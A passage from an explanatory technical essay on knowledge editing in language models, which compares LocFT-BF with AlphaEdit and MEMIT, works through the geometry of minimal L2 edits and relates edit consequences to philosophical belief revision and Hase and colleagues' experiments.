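| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 64.7% | 51.2% | 54.1% |

AlphaEdit performed best on Llama 3. On Mistral 7B, its success rate stayed below 7% on all three sets, while LocFT-BF's was at least 98.9%. LocFT-BF was also faster, taking 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per edit on Llama 3, compared with 11 to 14 seconds for AlphaEdit.

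Yang and colleagues were testing their own method, and several of them also wrote the *Mirage* paper. They chose which part of the model to train using three of the five general tests that appear in the final comparison, which gives LocFT-BF some advantage. LocFT-BF also has to store every past edit and retrain on all of them when new ones arrive. Solving for all the edits together helped the closed-form editors too, so some of LocFT-BF's gain may come from that rather than from fine-tuning.

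Even so, the result weakens the practical case for minimizing a distance. LocFT-BF kept the general scores close to the original model's without minimizing any distance, although it did limit the edit by changing only one matrix or layer. Those scores are averages, however, and as with Editable Training, an average can stay the same while many individual answers change.

This is also the only one of these comparisons to include large models. The other editors ran on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a few runs at 14 billion, where the strongest of them performed worse. After 1,000 edits with LocFT-BF, accuracy on paraphrases was 83.4% in the 7-billion version of Qwen2.5 but only 65% to 68% in the 72-billion version, while success on the edited questions stayed near 99%. Yang and colleagues searched for the best layer only in the smallest version, so a better choice of layer in the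 largest might have closed part of the gap. These results cover one method and one family of models, so they give little basis for predicting what happens above 72 billion parameters.

### Why a related input can stay wrong

None of these comparisons varies the size of an edit while keeping the method the same, so they can't directly show how minimising an edit affects behaviour outside the specification. For a single linear layer, the closed-form solution shows that the smallest L₂ edit that changes the output for a key k by r also changes the output for any other key k′ by r(k·k′)/‖k‖². If the two keys have the same length, this is r times the cosine of the angle between them.

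Let k = (1, 0) be the key for the listed question, k′ = (0.8, 0.6) the key for a paraphrase, and u = (0.8, −0.6) the key for an unrelated question. Suppose the model gives the new answer only if the output changes by at least 1. The minimal edit, (1, 0), changes the output by exactly 1 for the listed question and by 0.8 for both the paraphrase and the unrelated question. The listed question therefore gets the new answer, while the paraphrase keeps the old one. The formula depends only on the angles between keys, which needn't reflect how similar the questions are in meaning.

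Making the edit 25% larger would correct the paraphrase, but it would also increase the change in the output for the unrelated question from 0.8 to 1. Adding the paraphrase to the specification works better. The smallest edit is then (1, 1/3), which is only 5% larger than the original and changes the output for the unrelated question by 0.6.

The limited measurements available are consistent with this. Repeating MEMIT's edits on GPT-2 XL, which makes the edits larger, raised accuracy on paraphrases and lowered it on neighbouring facts. PREPARED preserved more accuracy than robust training but corrected fewer images with lighter or heavier fog. In the search behind LocFT-BF, training a whole layer gave better results on paraphrases than training a single matrix but preserved less general ability. That search didn't measure the size of the change, and training fewer weights doesn't always make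 it smaller.

The effect of the specification is clearer on CounterFact, whose so-called paraphrases put irrelevant text in front of the original prompt. MEMIT and AlphaEdit add similar random text when they compute an edit, and CounterFact was the only test set on which they beat LocFT-BF on paraphrases. When Yang and colleagues added the same kind of text to their training data, LocFT-BF overtook both.

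### Which other beliefs should change

Paraphrases test the same fact in different words, but it is harder to decide which other facts should change too. Philosophers have studied this problem as belief revision, i.e. how a rational agent should take in information that may contradict what it already believes. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that model editing inherits this problem, including its unsolved parts.

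The classical theory of belief revision, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, also has a principle of minimal change. When new information contradicts old beliefs, the agent should give up the beliefs that explain and inform least. But the theory usually assumes that the agent sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, and it requires the revised beliefs to be consistent. Minimal change determines only what these requirements leave open. A typical model edit has a much weaker requirement, one answer to one prompt, so minimization determines everything else.

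Minimization cannot supply the missing consequences by itself. Let d(S) be the distance from the original model to the nearest model that satisfies the specification S. Adding a consequence to S gives a stricter specification S′, which fewer models satisfy, so d(S′) ≥ d(S). If no minimal edit for S has the consequence, every edit that satisfies S′ is larger, and minimization rules it out. A minimal edit produces the consequences only when the network stores the related facts so that the smallest edit satisfying S changes them together. Otherwise, the specification has to include the consequences we want.

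Hase and colleagues tested whether they follow anyway. They generated 204 million tokens of text about an invented world in which some facts make others more likely, for example a person's university and occupation, and trained a language model with 83 million parameters on it. They then edited one fact at a time by fine-tuning and compared the result with an ideal Bayesian agent, which computes

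p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | university) · p(university),

where the sum runs over all universities. Suppose 70% of the graduates of a person's new university are politicians, compared with 10% at the old one. If the edit leaves a probability of 0.05 on the old university, the person should be a politician with probability 0.95 · 0.7 + 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.67.

The edited model gave the new fact every time, and its answers about other people hardly changed, so these edits would have scored highly on a standard locality test. But when the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question about the same person, the model gave the right answer in only 1% of cases.

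However, the 1% depends on what the ideal agent assumes. The formula does not use sentences about the person's own occupation. This suits the invented world, where each such sentence is a new random draw from the occupations typical of the university. In the real world, if many sources say that someone produced films, learning that she went to a different university is little reason to doubt them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible. The language model they edited was also very small, and they used only one editing method.

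It is therefore hard to write the right consequences down even in an artificial world. Hase and colleagues give reasons why nobody could do so in full for a general language model:

- An edit may fit several states of the world. If Obama and Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country.
- Some consequences are a matter of degree, and experts disagree about them. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but it isn't clear by how much.
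- The right conclusion depends on what else the model believes, which the person making the edit usually doesn't know.
- A sweeping edit, such as one that makes the moon consist of cheese, has more consequences than anyone could list.

Most benchmarks make an edit's consequences harder to check because they replace true facts with false ones. For example, nobody can look up what else would be true if Danielle Darrieux's native language were English. When an edit corrects a real error, its consequences can be checked against facts, even if those facts take a lot of work to collect.

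These objections rule out a complete specification, but a partial one can still help, as the prefixed prompts in CounterFact did. How much one can specify depends on the system. The designers of an aircraft network can state what it should do on whole regions of inputs. For a fact in a language model, one can list paraphrases, direct implications and some neighbouring facts that should stay the same. A longer list makes the edit larger and may make it impossible. The edit's effect on everything not listed still depends on how the network happens to represent the facts.
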